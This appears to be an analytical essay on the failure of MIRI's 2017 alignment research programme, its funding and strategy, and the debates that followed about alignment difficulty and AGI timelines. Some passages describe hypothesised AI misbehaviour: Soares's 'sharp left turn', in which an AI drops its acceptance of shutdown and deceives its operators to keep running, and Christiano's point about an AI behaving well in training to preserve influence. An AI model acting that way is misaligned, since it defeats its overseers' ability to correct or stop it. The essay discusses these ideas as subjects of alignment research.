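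His statement also covers only part of the programme. Soares had described three themes in 2018, and the project he now called a failure was the search for new foundations. MIRI cut back more broadly. Nine days after the update, it wrote in its newsletter that it had made less concrete progress than expected on the research it described in 2018 and was "scaling back our work on these research directions". Malo Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, quoted Soares's verdict and applied it to "the research push we began in 2017". The experiments or the work on transparent cognition may have gone better, but MIRI did not report any such success in the update.

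Soares did not say that anyone had refuted the theory behind the project. Bourgon wrote that many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in it. MIRI did not report a proof that no general method of optimisation can produce systems that people understand, or an experiment in which the central idea clearly failed, either of which might have refuted the theory.

In the same statement, he argued for moving to projects with "a real chance" of getting the first AGI systems built on alignable foundations. That had been the programme's goal, and he still wanted it. He did not say it was impossible, but he had lost most of his hope in one way of reaching it.

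He also did not say that the researchers had learned nothing. MIRI was considering whether to use theories and insights from the programme in its later plans, so it evidently thought some were worth keeping. But it did not publish them with the update, so readers could not check them. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee said that, in their personal opinion, "the research push of 2020/2021" had been the right bet but had resulted in "(essentially) nothing". Those dates do not fit the 2017 programme well, and the employee may have meant a later project.

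### Three possible causes

Soares was uncertain why the project had failed and named three possible causes: "implementation failures on our part", the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory.

If the implementation was at fault, MIRI may have pursued a sound idea badly. The researchers could have chosen the wrong experiments, hired the wrong people or divided the work poorly. The lack of outside feedback could have contributed, although Soares did not suggest this in his statement.

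People who have the right idea and work well can still fail if the domain is difficult. Fermat's last theorem was true, and excellent mathematicians worked on it, but it took more than 350 years to prove. MIRI's project might similarly have needed decades, or a piece of mathematics that no one had yet invented.

If the theory was flawed, more time and better management would not have saved the project. The theory could have been flawed if Charlie Steiner was right in 2018 that a capable system of any type will be very complicated.

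Even the researchers doing the work can find it hard to tell these causes apart. A researcher might believe that a certain design will keep the parts of a learning program easy to understand, write a small program to test this, and find that the parts come out tangled. Her code may contain a mistake, the design may need another year of work, or her belief may be false. A clear success would have counted against all three explanations, but each of them predicts slow progress.

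The right next step depends on why the research failed. Poor implementation is a reason to try again with a better approach, and Bourgon gave "discovering and correcting failures in how we approached this research" as one way to rescue the projects. A hard domain calls for more time or more people, while a flawed theory is a reason to stop. MIRI let some staff attempt a rescue while its leaders looked elsewhere, which is reasonable for people who do not know which explanation is right.

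Soares was already disappointed in 2019, before the pandemic. In March 2020 MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley to more rural areas, and it thought the move had helped. Many of its researchers lived and worked together in quiet places and found surprisingly large benefits. Research felt faster to them, with quicker feedback and more experiments on questions whose answers would change what they did next. According to Bourgon, the biggest change of direction that resulted was the shift away from the 2017 programme. These are the researchers' own impressions, but they suggest that the unusual year led MIRI to give up on the research sooner and did not cause its slow progress.

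### Research with a deadline

Soares said that he and his colleagues had lost hope partly because of "a sense that we were moving too slowly". He described the whole field of alignment as working under a deadline, since researchers have to find a way to align AGI before someone builds it. MIRI expected an unaligned AGI to kill everyone, so a method found afterwards would be useless. In most other research, such as mathematics, a result that comes twenty years later is still worth having.

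Suppose a research project needs another 20 years at its present pace. It will succeed with ten years to spare if AGI is 30 years away, but finish five years too late if AGI is 15 years away. The theorems, programs and notes produced so far are the same in both cases. A leader who used to expect AGI in 30 years and now expects it in 15 will stop calling the project promising and start calling it a failure, without having learned anything new about the research.

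We can write the condition for success as

W / v ≤ T,

where W is the amount of work left, v is the amount the team completes each year, and T is the number of years until AGI. If there are 100 units of work left and the team completes 5 a year, it needs 20 years. To finish in 15 it would have to complete about 6.7 units a year, which is a third faster. If the team then discovers that the problem is twice as large as it thought, it has to complete about 13.3 units a year. Time for adoption makes this harder still. If AI developers would need five years to switch to a new foundation, the team has only ten years for its research, and even the original 100 units would take 10 a year.

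Soares mentioned the pace of the work, "our sense of how far off AGI may be", and MIRI's sense of how difficult alignment is, but he did not put a number on any of them. His statement therefore does not show how much of the lost hope came from disappointing research and how much from a belief that AGI was closer.

No one knows T, so a slow project keeps some chance of finishing in time. If the leaders of a 20-year project think there is a 50% chance that AGI is more than 20 years away, the project has a 50% chance, in their view, of finishing first. If they lower that figure to 20%, the project still has two-fifths of its earlier value to them. A colleague who expected AGI later could reasonably continue research that the leaders had dropped. MIRI's staff did disagree about timelines, which may be one reason some of them wanted to rescue the programme.

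One objection to Soares's reasoning is that abandoning a slow project helps only if people can find a faster one, and MIRI did not have one. Soares described MIRI as "regrouping, weighing our options, and searching for plans" that might still work. Searching also takes time, so in the example, a team with 15 years that spends three looking for a new plan must find one that takes no more than 12.

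Soares could answer that a project certain to finish too late is worth nothing for this purpose, so MIRI loses nothing by stopping it. That is a good answer if the estimate of the remaining work is reliable. It is weaker if such research goes years without results and then produces several quickly, as Soares had said it sometimes does, because the current pace is then a poor guide to how long the rest will take. But he had also said in 2019 that he expected better results fairly soon, so a disappointing year was some evidence that no such burst was coming. Stopping on that evidence was reasonable, but someone with more patience or later timelines could have carried on.

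### What MIRI continued

MIRI continued to do research, including on agent foundations, though readers have sometimes taken the update to mean that it gave up all its research, or at least agent foundations. The 2017 programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years, but MIRI ran many others alongside it. The two pieces of public work from 2020 that Bourgon singled out as the most interesting were both about problems that agent foundations had raised.

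One was Cartesian frames, by Scott Garrabrant. The boundary between an agent and its environment is fixed in textbook models, but Garrabrant wanted to treat it as depending on how we choose to divide up a situation. A Cartesian frame is like a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell contains the resulting state of the world.

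The same physical situation can give different tables, depending on what we count as the agent. If we count only the driver of a car, the condition of the brakes belongs to the environment and helps determine the column. If we count the driver and the car together, the brakes help determine the row. Garrabrant was especially interested in how to define a "subagent", such as the driver in this example, in a way that still works when the description is only approximate.

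The other was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel. An ordinary probabilistic reasoner has a list of hypotheses about its environment, and the usual guarantees that it will learn well assume that one of them is true. No real AI can list every possibility in full detail, so Kosoy and Appel let a hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

For example, a hypothesis about an endless string of digits might be that every second digit is 0, with the others left unspecified. The reasoner judges each action by the worst average result that the hypothesis allows, so it will bet on 0 for every second digit but turn down any bet on the others that it could lose. Bourgon found the framework interesting mainly because it seemed to apply to so many problems, including decision theory and the situation of an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. Kosoy said it made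 it possible to apply learning theory where it had previously seemed not to fit.

Some of MIRI's public work was about the kind of AI that other organisations were building. Evan Hubinger, who had joined in 2019, published a comparison of 11 "prosaic" proposals for making advanced AI safe, meaning proposals that extend existing machine learning techniques instead of relying on a new foundation. He asked whether each proposal would give the AI the right training objective, whether the trained system would adopt it, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones on training cost and performance. Abram Demski published a research agenda on how an AI could learn norms, and he and Garrabrant expanded their introduction to agent foundations.

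Bourgon wrote that most of MIRI's research outside the 2017 programme was "nondisclosed-by-default as well", and warned that the public work did not represent MIRI's research as a whole. Outsiders therefore could not use the list of publications to estimate how much of MIRI's effort had stopped.

The mistaken reading exaggerates a real cutback. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had started to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Bourgon later said that over the following two years MIRI gave "smaller-scale support" to both agent foundations and the 2017 programme while its leaders looked for better plans. Neither line of work ended in December 2020, but MIRI no longer organised itself around the 2017 programme.

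### Staff, money and the next plan

Some of the people MIRI had recruited for the programme left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Some stayed to try to rescue the 2017 research, and others turned to different experiments. Bourgon did not say how many were in each group. A year earlier, MIRI had planned to add ten researchers and engineers.

A shortage of money did not force the decision. Bourgon listed $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy in 2020, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), and about $1.1 million from other donors. He also announced an SFF award of $563,000 for future research. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, compared with a central forecast of $6.8 million. Most of the difference came from moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic.

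Bourgon was not planning an immediate large cut in spending. He expected MIRI to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021, but called the budget fairly uncertain because MIRI was more likely than usual to change its strategy. According to MIRI, its annual spending between 2019 and 2023 peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and was lowest in 2022, at $5.4 million, about 30% less.

MIRI did not hold a formal fundraiser that winter. Bourgon said this was partly because it had already received strong support and partly because its research was in transition. He preferred to wait until its plans were "more solid" before making a case to donors. MIRI's next formal fundraiser was in 2025.

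MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the previous campaign raised only $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy of keeping research private, or could not compare MIRI with other charities without seeing more of its work. MIRI could not tell how much this mattered, because there were other plausible explanations. Cryptocurrency was worth much less than in 2017, changes in US tax law had led some people to give at different times, and no one gave more than $100,000. But the donors' comments show that secrecy was by then costing MIRI at least some donations, as Soares had expected.

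Bourgon described three possibilities for what MIRI might do next, which it could also combine:

- It could become a home for a variety of research approaches, whose researchers would exchange ideas. This would make sense if MIRI no longer knew which approach was best.
- It could explore for a while and then commit to an entirely new approach, if it found one with a real chance of making AGI go well.
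- It could use theories and insights from the 2017 programme in a different form.

MIRI had not chosen between the research directions it was considering and was still trying to think of others. Bourgon said the new directions were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere, because MIRI's leaders had lost hope in their own research without becoming more hopeful about other people's.

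## How the failure lowered MIRI's hopes

People who call MIRI's leaders pessimistic may mean that the leaders think AI will probably cause a catastrophe, that they have no plan they believe in for preventing one, or that they doubt their own work will help. A person can be pessimistic in one of these ways without the others. For example, someone may expect a catastrophe but still have a plan they think could prevent it, or may think the problem can be solved but that someone else will have to solve it.

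MIRI's leaders feared a catastrophe long before their research programme failed. In his 2018 announcement, Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR, who thought that humanity "sure seems kinda sunk" unless someone resolved many more confusions before the deadline. She also said that MIRI seemed to have "a fighting chance".

Many researchers with no stake in the programme also thought the danger was high. In June 2021 Bensinger published *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, based on answers from people at OpenAI, Open Philanthropy, MIRI and elsewhere. Respondents answered two questions about how likely AI was to leave humanity's future much worse than it could have been. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the averages were about 30% and 40%. Someone at MIRI could therefore have given a high figure even without the programme's failure, though the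 failure may help to explain why MIRI's leaders became gloomier than most of their field.

The failure had a more direct effect on whether Yudkowsky and Soares had a plan. In June 2022 a reader asked about MIRI's situation, and someone at MIRI, apparently Bensinger, answered that the two men were "discouraged". He said they felt their past research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to work on themselves or to make MIRI's main focus. In a follow-up he said that MIRI's projects had produced results, but too slowly given how soon the two expected AGI. He warned that neither had reviewed his account and that he might have their views wrong.

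The failure also made Yudkowsky and Soares doubt their own usefulness as researchers. The reply still described trying to solve alignment directly as the most useful thing the world could be doing, even if the two men were not the best people to do it just then. Its author wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that much of the field could move to whichever worked best. By January 2024 their doubts extended to other people's work. MIRI reported that both thought humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to find ways to make humans smarter first, and then leave alignment to those smarter humans.

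### Bensinger's reasons for hope

The most direct evidence that the failure removed a reason for hope is Bensinger's *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021). He basically agreed with Yudkowsky's dark view of the situation, but he had seen readers take "very dire" to mean "hopeless". So in December 2021 he published a list of reasons for hope that he had written for a few friends in 2018.

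He said he would now remove some of the reasons, such as "Nate and Eliezer feel pretty good about MIRI's current research", and add others, such as the possibility that AGI was surprisingly far off. Overall, he was "quantitatively a bit more pessimistic" than in 2018.

No item on the published list has the exact words he wanted to remove, but two come close. In one, he deferred to Soares, Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and other MIRI researchers, who thought the problem was "doable", and said they were the kind of people who would drop their research if its chance of success seemed too low to them. Two years later, Soares and Yudkowsky stopped focusing on that research for roughly that reason. Anyone who had found their persistence encouraging in 2018 should, by the same reasoning, have found this discouraging. The other item mentions causes for optimism specific to MIRI's approach but doesn't explain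 them in detail.

Most of the list did not depend on the 2017 programme. Bensinger thought that humanity had a remarkably good record of solving technical problems, and that one success makes ten thousand failed attempts irrelevant. He compared alignment to the Moon landing, which a single project achieved without first fixing the rest of the world. In his view, people had barely tried approaches unlike MIRI's, and specialists in computer security might still take up the problem. He also argued that no one knew enough about alignment to be confident it was hopeless. A person who thinks hard and finds no solution can easily feel that none exists, even when there is much left to learn.

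Bensinger's list has 18 items, two of which he redacted, but counting them does not show how much each contributed to his hope. His phrase "a bit" suggests that he did not lose much hope himself. He warned that the list was casual and deliberately one-sided, and that MIRI had not vetted it. The list is good evidence of Bensinger's views, but only indirect evidence of Yudkowsky's and Soares's.

### A reconstruction of the argument

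MIRI did not publish a step-by-step argument from the failure to its later pessimism. The following reconstruction combines claims that its staff made at different times:

1. If developers build AGI by gradient descent, no one will be able to align it in the time available.
2. Existing alignment proposals miss the central difficulties.
3. MIRI's attempt to find an alternative to gradient descent has failed.
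4. MIRI has no replacement for it.

So no known plan has a real chance of working.

MIRI already believed the first two claims when the programme was going well. In 2017 it did not expect that most kinds of AGI could be aligned without delays of several years, and in 2018 Soares thought systems like those that existed then would be too opaque to align. MIRI wrote in the December 2020 update that its research leaders remained "quite pessimistic" about most proposals they had seen.

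The lack of a replacement mattered much less while MIRI still believed in the programme. In 2018 Soares already considered current methods unsafe, but he thought it "very possible" that MIRI could resolve enough confusion in time. The new reason for pessimism in December 2020 was that MIRI's alternative to those methods had failed.

The argument also assumes that governments and companies will not hold back from building AGI. MIRI later wrote that, until recently, it had much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of an international agreement had seemed so obvious. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares wrote that the chance of getting the leading AGI teams to cooperate had passed in about 2015. He still supported attempts to form an alliance, and agreed that good enough global coordination would solve the problem.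 Readers who think an international agreement is more likely can accept all four claims and still think there is a plan.

Even if the argument is sound, it covers only known plans. Someone could still think of a new plan, or AGI could arrive late enough for a slow plan to work.

### Aligning deep learning in time

A commenter on Bensinger's list argued that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, "and lost on that bet just as heavily". Bensinger agreed that MIRI had bet against it in two ways. First, before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not predicted that neural networks would be so important. He had expected an approach that used neither neural networks nor hand-written rules to reach milestones such as mastering Go. Second, MIRI had bet that it could find a kind of AI that was easier to align.

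But Bensinger did not think MIRI had lost its most important bet, that deep learning would be too opaque to align. MIRI was as pessimistic about this as ever. He asked how the world could reach a very good outcome if developers built the first AGI with the methods of 2021.

Bensinger was right to separate these questions. The quickest way to build a powerful AI may also be one of the hardest to make safe. If so, every success of deep learning makes MIRI's worry more urgent. But MIRI's continued belief in its prediction was not evidence that the prediction was true, and no one could test it directly before AGI existed.

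The commenter partly agreed that deep learning could not be aligned with high certainty, but suggested that an AGI might need to be only slightly better aligned than a human. Researchers could try to learn how the brain produces empathy and altruism, build something similar into neural networks, and test and improve the results in simulated worlds.

Bensinger accepted that an AGI as well aligned as a person would remove nearly all the danger. He also thought computer scientists could align deep networks robustly given enough time, but he doubted they would have it. Once AGI existed, he expected people to have at most a few years to stop anyone from destroying the world with it, and he thought the commenter's project suited a civilisation that had centuries. Another commenter was cautiously optimistic that researchers could work out how the brain produces empathy in years rather than decades.

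Much of the disagreement was therefore about how long the work would take and how long people would have. Soares put the odds of AGI by 2070 at about 85%, in a remark that prefaces a discussion Yudkowsky held with other researchers in September 2021. That figure is consistent with AGI arriving in five years or in forty, so it does not show whether a slow research project could finish in time.

Soares had a further reason to doubt that success with today's systems would carry over to AGI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, published in June 2022, he argued that an AI's abilities will generalise better than its alignment, meaning they will carry over more reliably to situations unlike its training. He imagined a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues objectives its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, does not strip-mine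 the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions well. The company decides from this that alignment is easy.

At some point the AI becomes general enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training in them. Soares called this change a "sharp left turn". The AI's methods for thinking accurately work well in the new subjects, but its willingness to be shut down disappears, and it may deceive its operators to keep running.

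Soares explained the difference by comparing good reasoning to arithmetic. Sharing out apples and counting coins use the same simple rules, so practice at one helps with the other. Many different training tasks likewise teach an AI the same lessons about how to think. But accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal, so those lessons do not make the AI more likely to adopt the goal its builders intended. An AI that understands its situation can also see that it will achieve less if someone switches it off. He expected this reasoning to override whatever habit of accepting shutdown the AI had learned in training.

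This is a plausible way for alignment to fail, but it depends on what the AI learns in training. Better reasoning could well defeat obedience that is only a shallow habit, but if the AI has come to want what its operators want, better reasoning would help it to serve them. Soares thought training would by default produce the shallow habit, mainly because evolution did something similar with people. He acknowledged that he was summarising his position more than arguing for it.

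Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, disputed both the sudden change and the comparison with evolution. Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, was replying to Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin", but many of his points also apply to Soares. He saw no foreseeable way of building AI that would require alignment to survive a single leap from low to high intelligence, since developers could keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increased.

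Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection, because people can deliberately shape what an AI learns. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the whole present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans carefully managed the breeding, the process might break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. This is a thought experiment, and a commenter who agreed with almost all of Christiano's post was still "pretty uncertain" what to expect from it.

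Christiano agreed with part of Soares's case. He thought an AI would more reliably learn how the world works than learn to be "generally nice". He also thought that, above some level of ability, an AI with almost any motive might behave well in training to preserve its influence.

Gradual AI progress would not be enough to show that Christiano is right. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* described a future in which AI improves gradually and predictably, then jumps to superintelligence. Developers who want AI to help with alignment would have to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than people. The commenter thought the main disagreement was over how hard it would be to stop there.

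By 2025 several more generations of AI had appeared, but people still disagreed. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, includes an argument that alignment generalises further than abilities do, the opposite of Soares's view. The reviewer traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise an AI and how much it will do on its own. An AI that works alone has more chances to reach conclusions that no one has checked. The reviewer was mostly pessimistic, but suggested some approaches that might work.

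One reader of the review was more optimistic because AI abilities seemed to be growing smoothly. The reader argued that before building each new generation of models, developers could learn from the last one and add whatever was missing to the training data or to the document that describes how the model should behave. The reader admitted this could fail if AI began to improve itself quickly, especially without human involvement. Someone replied, in what they called an uncharitable reading, that this amounted to expecting no sharp left turn ever because there had not been one yet.

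The smooth progress should still count for something. Soares wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could not say in advance what they were. Suppose someone puts a 50% chance on such a turn eventually happening, and thinks that if it is coming there is a 40% chance it would have happened by now. Seeing no turn should lower the 50% to

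(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%.

If that person thought there was a 5% chance of seeing it this early, the estimate would fall only to about 49%. An optimist and a pessimist can therefore reasonably change their minds by very different amounts after seeing the same well-behaved models.

Soares did not think that an AI's good answers to moral questions revealed much about how hard alignment was, because he expected such answers even from a system whose alignment would later fail. This reasoning is consistent, but it makes his view difficult to test in time. He admitted that sceptics would probably remain unconvinced until it was too late, and said he did not find this convenient.

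### Whether anyone was working on the hard parts

Soares said it was "flatly false" that he was pessimistic because his own failure had convinced him that alignment was extraordinarily difficult. He thought researchers had to master a new scientific field, as people had done many times before. Intelligence might be more complicated than physics, but people also have some direct access to a working mind. Researchers would probably have to understand general intelligence before they had much experience of working with it, which made the task harder, but not hard enough to make him lose hope.

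He was pessimistic because he thought almost no one was trying to solve the central problem. He predicted "death by problem not assailed" rather than "death by problem too hard".

To support this, Soares went through about a dozen approaches in July 2022 and asked how each would keep an AI aligned through a sharp left turn. One was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. Soares replied that no one knew how to make an AI keep any goal its builders chose through the change, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible. Truth is much harder to define than diamond, so this plan depended on solving the easier problem and added the difficulty of defining truth.

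Another approach was to train a second system to report what the first one knows, including any plans to deceive. Soares compared this to scientists scanning the brains of animals throughout their evolution. They might understand the visual system very well, then find their tools of little use when one species started to think about abstract mathematics. A second system that could keep up with the first would have to be very capable itself, and someone would have to make sure it kept reporting honestly.

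He was just as critical of a plan from Evan Hubinger. As Soares understood it, Hubinger wanted to find a training method that produces capable, aligned AIs, and then make it public so that everyone would use it. Soares thought the plan assumed a solution to the hard problem and also had two other requirements.

Soares strongly supported interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, but thought that most of its researchers were aiming too low. He also praised John Wentworth's theory that very different minds will tend to use the same basic concepts. If it were true, people might be able to identify an AI's concepts and choose which it should pursue. Soares did not believe the theory's main hypothesis, but he thought that if the research succeeded, it would solve a large part of the problem.

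He counted Garrabrant and Kosoy, whom MIRI supported, among the few people working on the hard parts. But he expected that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like theirs would take a century to provide enough understanding to align an AI. He thought early breakthroughs, or having fifty people do such work instead of three to six, might shorten this.

Soares's review states clearly what he was looking for, but it is not an independent assessment of the field. He wrote most of his criticisms as imaginary conversations, showed only a few of them to the people concerned, and warned that he had probably misunderstood some of the plans. While making the list, he was slightly surprised by how many approaches had some bearing on the hard problem, though he thought most of the field's effort was going elsewhere.

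He wrote that the odds might start to look good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely unrelated approaches like Wentworth's, even if he expected each one to fail. Suppose each has a 1% chance of success and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With only five such approaches, it is about 5%. Losing one serious attempt matters much more when there are so few. Soares did not cite his own failed project as a reason for his pessimism in these posts, but his complaint about neglect helps to explain why its failure would have been so discouraging, since he had presumably counted it among those few attempts.

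Christiano agreed that alignment was neglected. He thought that many projects made no progress on the key difficulties, partly because researchers preferred problems they could solve. He also thought that no current plan was especially likely to work without a lot of changes. But he did not expect a successful civilisation to have the kind of plan Yudkowsky was looking for. In his view, people usually start with methods that do not work well enough and improve them as they learn.

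Much therefore depends on what researchers can learn before AGI arrives. Christiano agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical attempt, but he thought they could learn from earlier attempts. For example, they can build small models of alignment failures and study whether an AI changes its behaviour to deceive its programmers. If he is right, "no known plan has a real chance" may be true of current plans but give little reason for despair.

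Christiano was concerned about this. He thought companies could probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures would not force them to solve it. He also thought that if the problem turned out to be severe and appeared quickly, the world would be much better off with a plan that at least looked workable on paper.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had inferred too much from his own difficulties. People had spent very little effort on alignment in total, and Christiano doubted that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. For example, he thought MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, was "not much evidence" that corrigibility was unworkable. He gave little support for his low estimate of MIRI, and noted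 that he was stating most of his disagreements without argument. But his general point is sound, because a failed attempt is weak evidence that a problem is unsolvable if the people who made it would also have failed at many solvable problems.

One can also share MIRI's complaint about neglect and be optimistic. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and argues that the field is not on track. It nonetheless describes alignment as a solvable machine learning problem that people could study scientifically as models became more advanced. If so, more people and more experiments can remedy the neglect. Soares was less hopeful because he thought most experiments on current models would not reveal the difficulties he feared, so a larger field might only do more of the wrong work.

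### What MIRI had left

The claims that MIRI's alternative had failed and that MIRI had no replacement were true of what its leaders were willing to make their main work, but less true of MIRI as a whole. In December 2020 some staff were still trying to rescue the programme. According to the June 2022 reply, researchers were still working on MIRI's earlier lines of research or something similar, though Yudkowsky and Soares were not working on any of it themselves.

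According to the same reply, Yudkowsky had a handful of ideas worth pursuing, but MIRI lacked people who could lead such projects, understand what made each idea promising and keep sight of that without constant correction. MIRI was therefore short of people as well as ideas, and might have attempted more with a few more research leaders. But nothing in the reply suggested that Yudkowsky or Soares was confident enough in any one idea to organise MIRI around it.

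### Why an expected failure lowered hope

When MIRI announced plans for more experiments in December 2017, it reminded donors that "most things tried don't work". Bensinger wrote in 2021 that MIRI had thought its search for a more alignable kind of AI would probably fail, but that success would be valuable enough to justify trying. Why, then, should a failure that MIRI thought likely have made anyone more pessimistic?

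As an invented example, suppose MIRI sees three possible routes to a good outcome, at most one of which can work. It gives its own programme a 10% chance of working and each of the other two 5%, so the total chance of a good outcome is 20%.

MIRI then learns that its programme has failed. It thought this was 90% likely, but it has still lost the 10% chance that things would go better. The other two routes account for 10 of the remaining 90 percentage points, so the chance of a good outcome is now

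(5 + 5) / (100 − 10) ≈ 11%.

The original 20% already allowed for the likely failure. It was an average of a 10% chance of learning that the programme had worked and a 90% chance of being left with about 11%:

0.10 × 100% + 0.90 × 11.1% ≈ 20%.

Since success would have raised MIRI's hopes enormously, the much more likely failure had to lower them somewhat.

How far MIRI's hopes fell depends on how much they rested on the programme. If MIRI had given its own programme 2% and the other routes 9% each, the total would again have been 20%, but failure would have lowered it only to about 18%. MIRI had a poor opinion of other people's proposals, so the failure would have lowered its hopes more than those of someone who thought well of those proposals.

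The programme had also only "largely failed", so a little hope remained. If the programme in the first example still had a 2% chance after the bad news, the total would be about 13%. All these figures assume that the failure is no evidence about the other routes and that MIRI has not changed its view of when AGI will arrive. The real calculation was more complicated, because Soares judged the programme partly by whether it was moving fast enough to finish before AGI arrived.

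In the first example, the chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 89%, so the chance of success falls by almost half, from 20% to 11%. MIRI's leaders have also lost the approach they were working on themselves. Someone who looked only at the chance of catastrophe might say that MIRI had always been pessimistic and had become slightly more so.

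## What MIRI said and did in 2021 and 2022

From late 2021 Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about their pessimism much more often and more bluntly, partly because they had lost hope and partly because the failure of the 2017 programme gave them more time to write and fewer reasons to keep quiet. Some of the pessimism that was new to readers may therefore have been years old.

### Why the failure led to more writing

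In 2018 Soares had seen time spent explaining MIRI's ideas as time taken away from research. By 2022 he and Yudkowsky were no longer leading any research. According to the June 2022 reply about MIRI's situation, sharing their views now competed with "fewer high-value uses" of their time. The reply gave "aumanning" as an example of what they would rather work on. The word comes from a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. At MIRI it meant talking through disagreements in the hope that people's views would converge.

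In an April 2022 comment, Bensinger wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had also become less confident about which actions would best reduce the danger. He said that, as a result, they now thought a good outcome was much more likely if more people discussed the problem candidly and thought about it clearly. He showed the comment to both men, who endorsed it.

Yudkowsky gave a further reason that month. For some time he had tried not to alarm people, in case they panicked and got in the way of something useful, but he wrote that there were now "no plans left to avoid disrupting".

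MIRI was now more open about its views on AI and the state of the field, but it did not release the algorithms and experiments from the 2017 programme.

### More pessimism or more publication

The best way to tell whether MIRI lost hope or just published more of its views would be to compare private estimates of the chance of catastrophe made by the same people at MIRI in 2016, 2019 and 2022. Only fragments of such a record are public. Steady estimates would mean that MIRI had mainly started to publish what it already thought. A sharp rise around 2020 would point to the failure of the research programme, or to something else that happened at about that time, as the cause.

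Soares was pessimistic at first, then more hopeful, then pessimistic again. Bensinger cited a newspaper's 2014 paraphrase of Soares, from before he ran MIRI, which gave only a 5% chance that people would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. Soares became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and for a time he gave humanity a better than 10% chance. The reasons he gave Bensinger for later lowering this estimate were unrelated to MIRI's research. He lowered it once when the political situation got worse, and again when he decided that some of the key people did not understand the problem as well as he had thought.

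In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote as if humanity's chance of survival rounded to zero. He recalled that he had worked hardest when it seemed to be around 50%, but he did not say when that was, so it is unclear whether he lost most of his hope before or after the programme failed.

Five people from MIRI answered Bensinger's 2021 survey. On the question where the median answer among all respondents was 30%, they answered 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Bensinger did not think the range of views at MIRI changed much over the following year, when its leaders began to publish their most pessimistic assessments. This is the best evidence that MIRI's public expression of pessimism increased faster than the pessimism itself in that period. But five answers are very few, and the survey took place after the programme had failed, so it cannot show what they thought before.

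In June 2022 MIRI also released a text that Yudkowsky had drafted in 2017. Staff had wanted to publish it for years but had never produced a revision they were happy with, so Bensinger proposed releasing the draft almost unedited, with reminders of its date. The draft was written too early to reflect the 2020 failure, and its release shows only that MIRI had changed its mind about publishing.

### Looking for a plan in 2021

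In its January 2024 retrospective, MIRI listed four main activities for 2021 and 2022: looking for more promising plans, giving some support to its older research, talking with others working on the danger from AI, and writing up its background views. The agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. In 2021 MIRI also considered leaving the San Francisco Bay Area permanently, but it stayed in Berkeley.

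MIRI did more to help other organisations. It helped set up a shared workspace for groups such as Redwood Research, a new laboratory that ran alignment experiments on existing AI. It also often advised engineers and researchers to apply to Redwood if they did not fit MIRI's more unusual openings. Three years earlier, MIRI had been trying to recruit such engineers itself. MIRI's own new project in late 2021, the Visible Thoughts Project, concerned language models.

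### The September 2021 discussion

In early September 2021 Yudkowsky took questions in an online chat from invited participants, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*.

Someone asked how he would reassign the researchers present if he could dictate their work. He first answered "I don't know". He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. He thought people could only hope for what he called a miracle and prepare to make use of it. He meant that some part of his picture of the world would turn out to be wrong in a helpful way.

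Yudkowsky blamed this mainly on technical difficulties. Even if the leading companies cooperated, he expected someone else to build AGI between three months and two years after the first company could. To stop the others, the first company would need a sufficiently powerful AGI, and he did not think anyone could align such a system in that time.

Yudkowsky came closest to describing the effect of MIRI's failure when he asked what other people were supposed to do about alignment research "when I'm not sure what to try there myself". He had "a few stupid ideas" for machine learning projects, but they needed a sizeable team of trustworthy people who would not publish their results, and he did not know of one. Although MIRI's private programme had failed, he still wondered whether the AI company Anthropic might let him work with five people on a project closed off from the rest of its staff.

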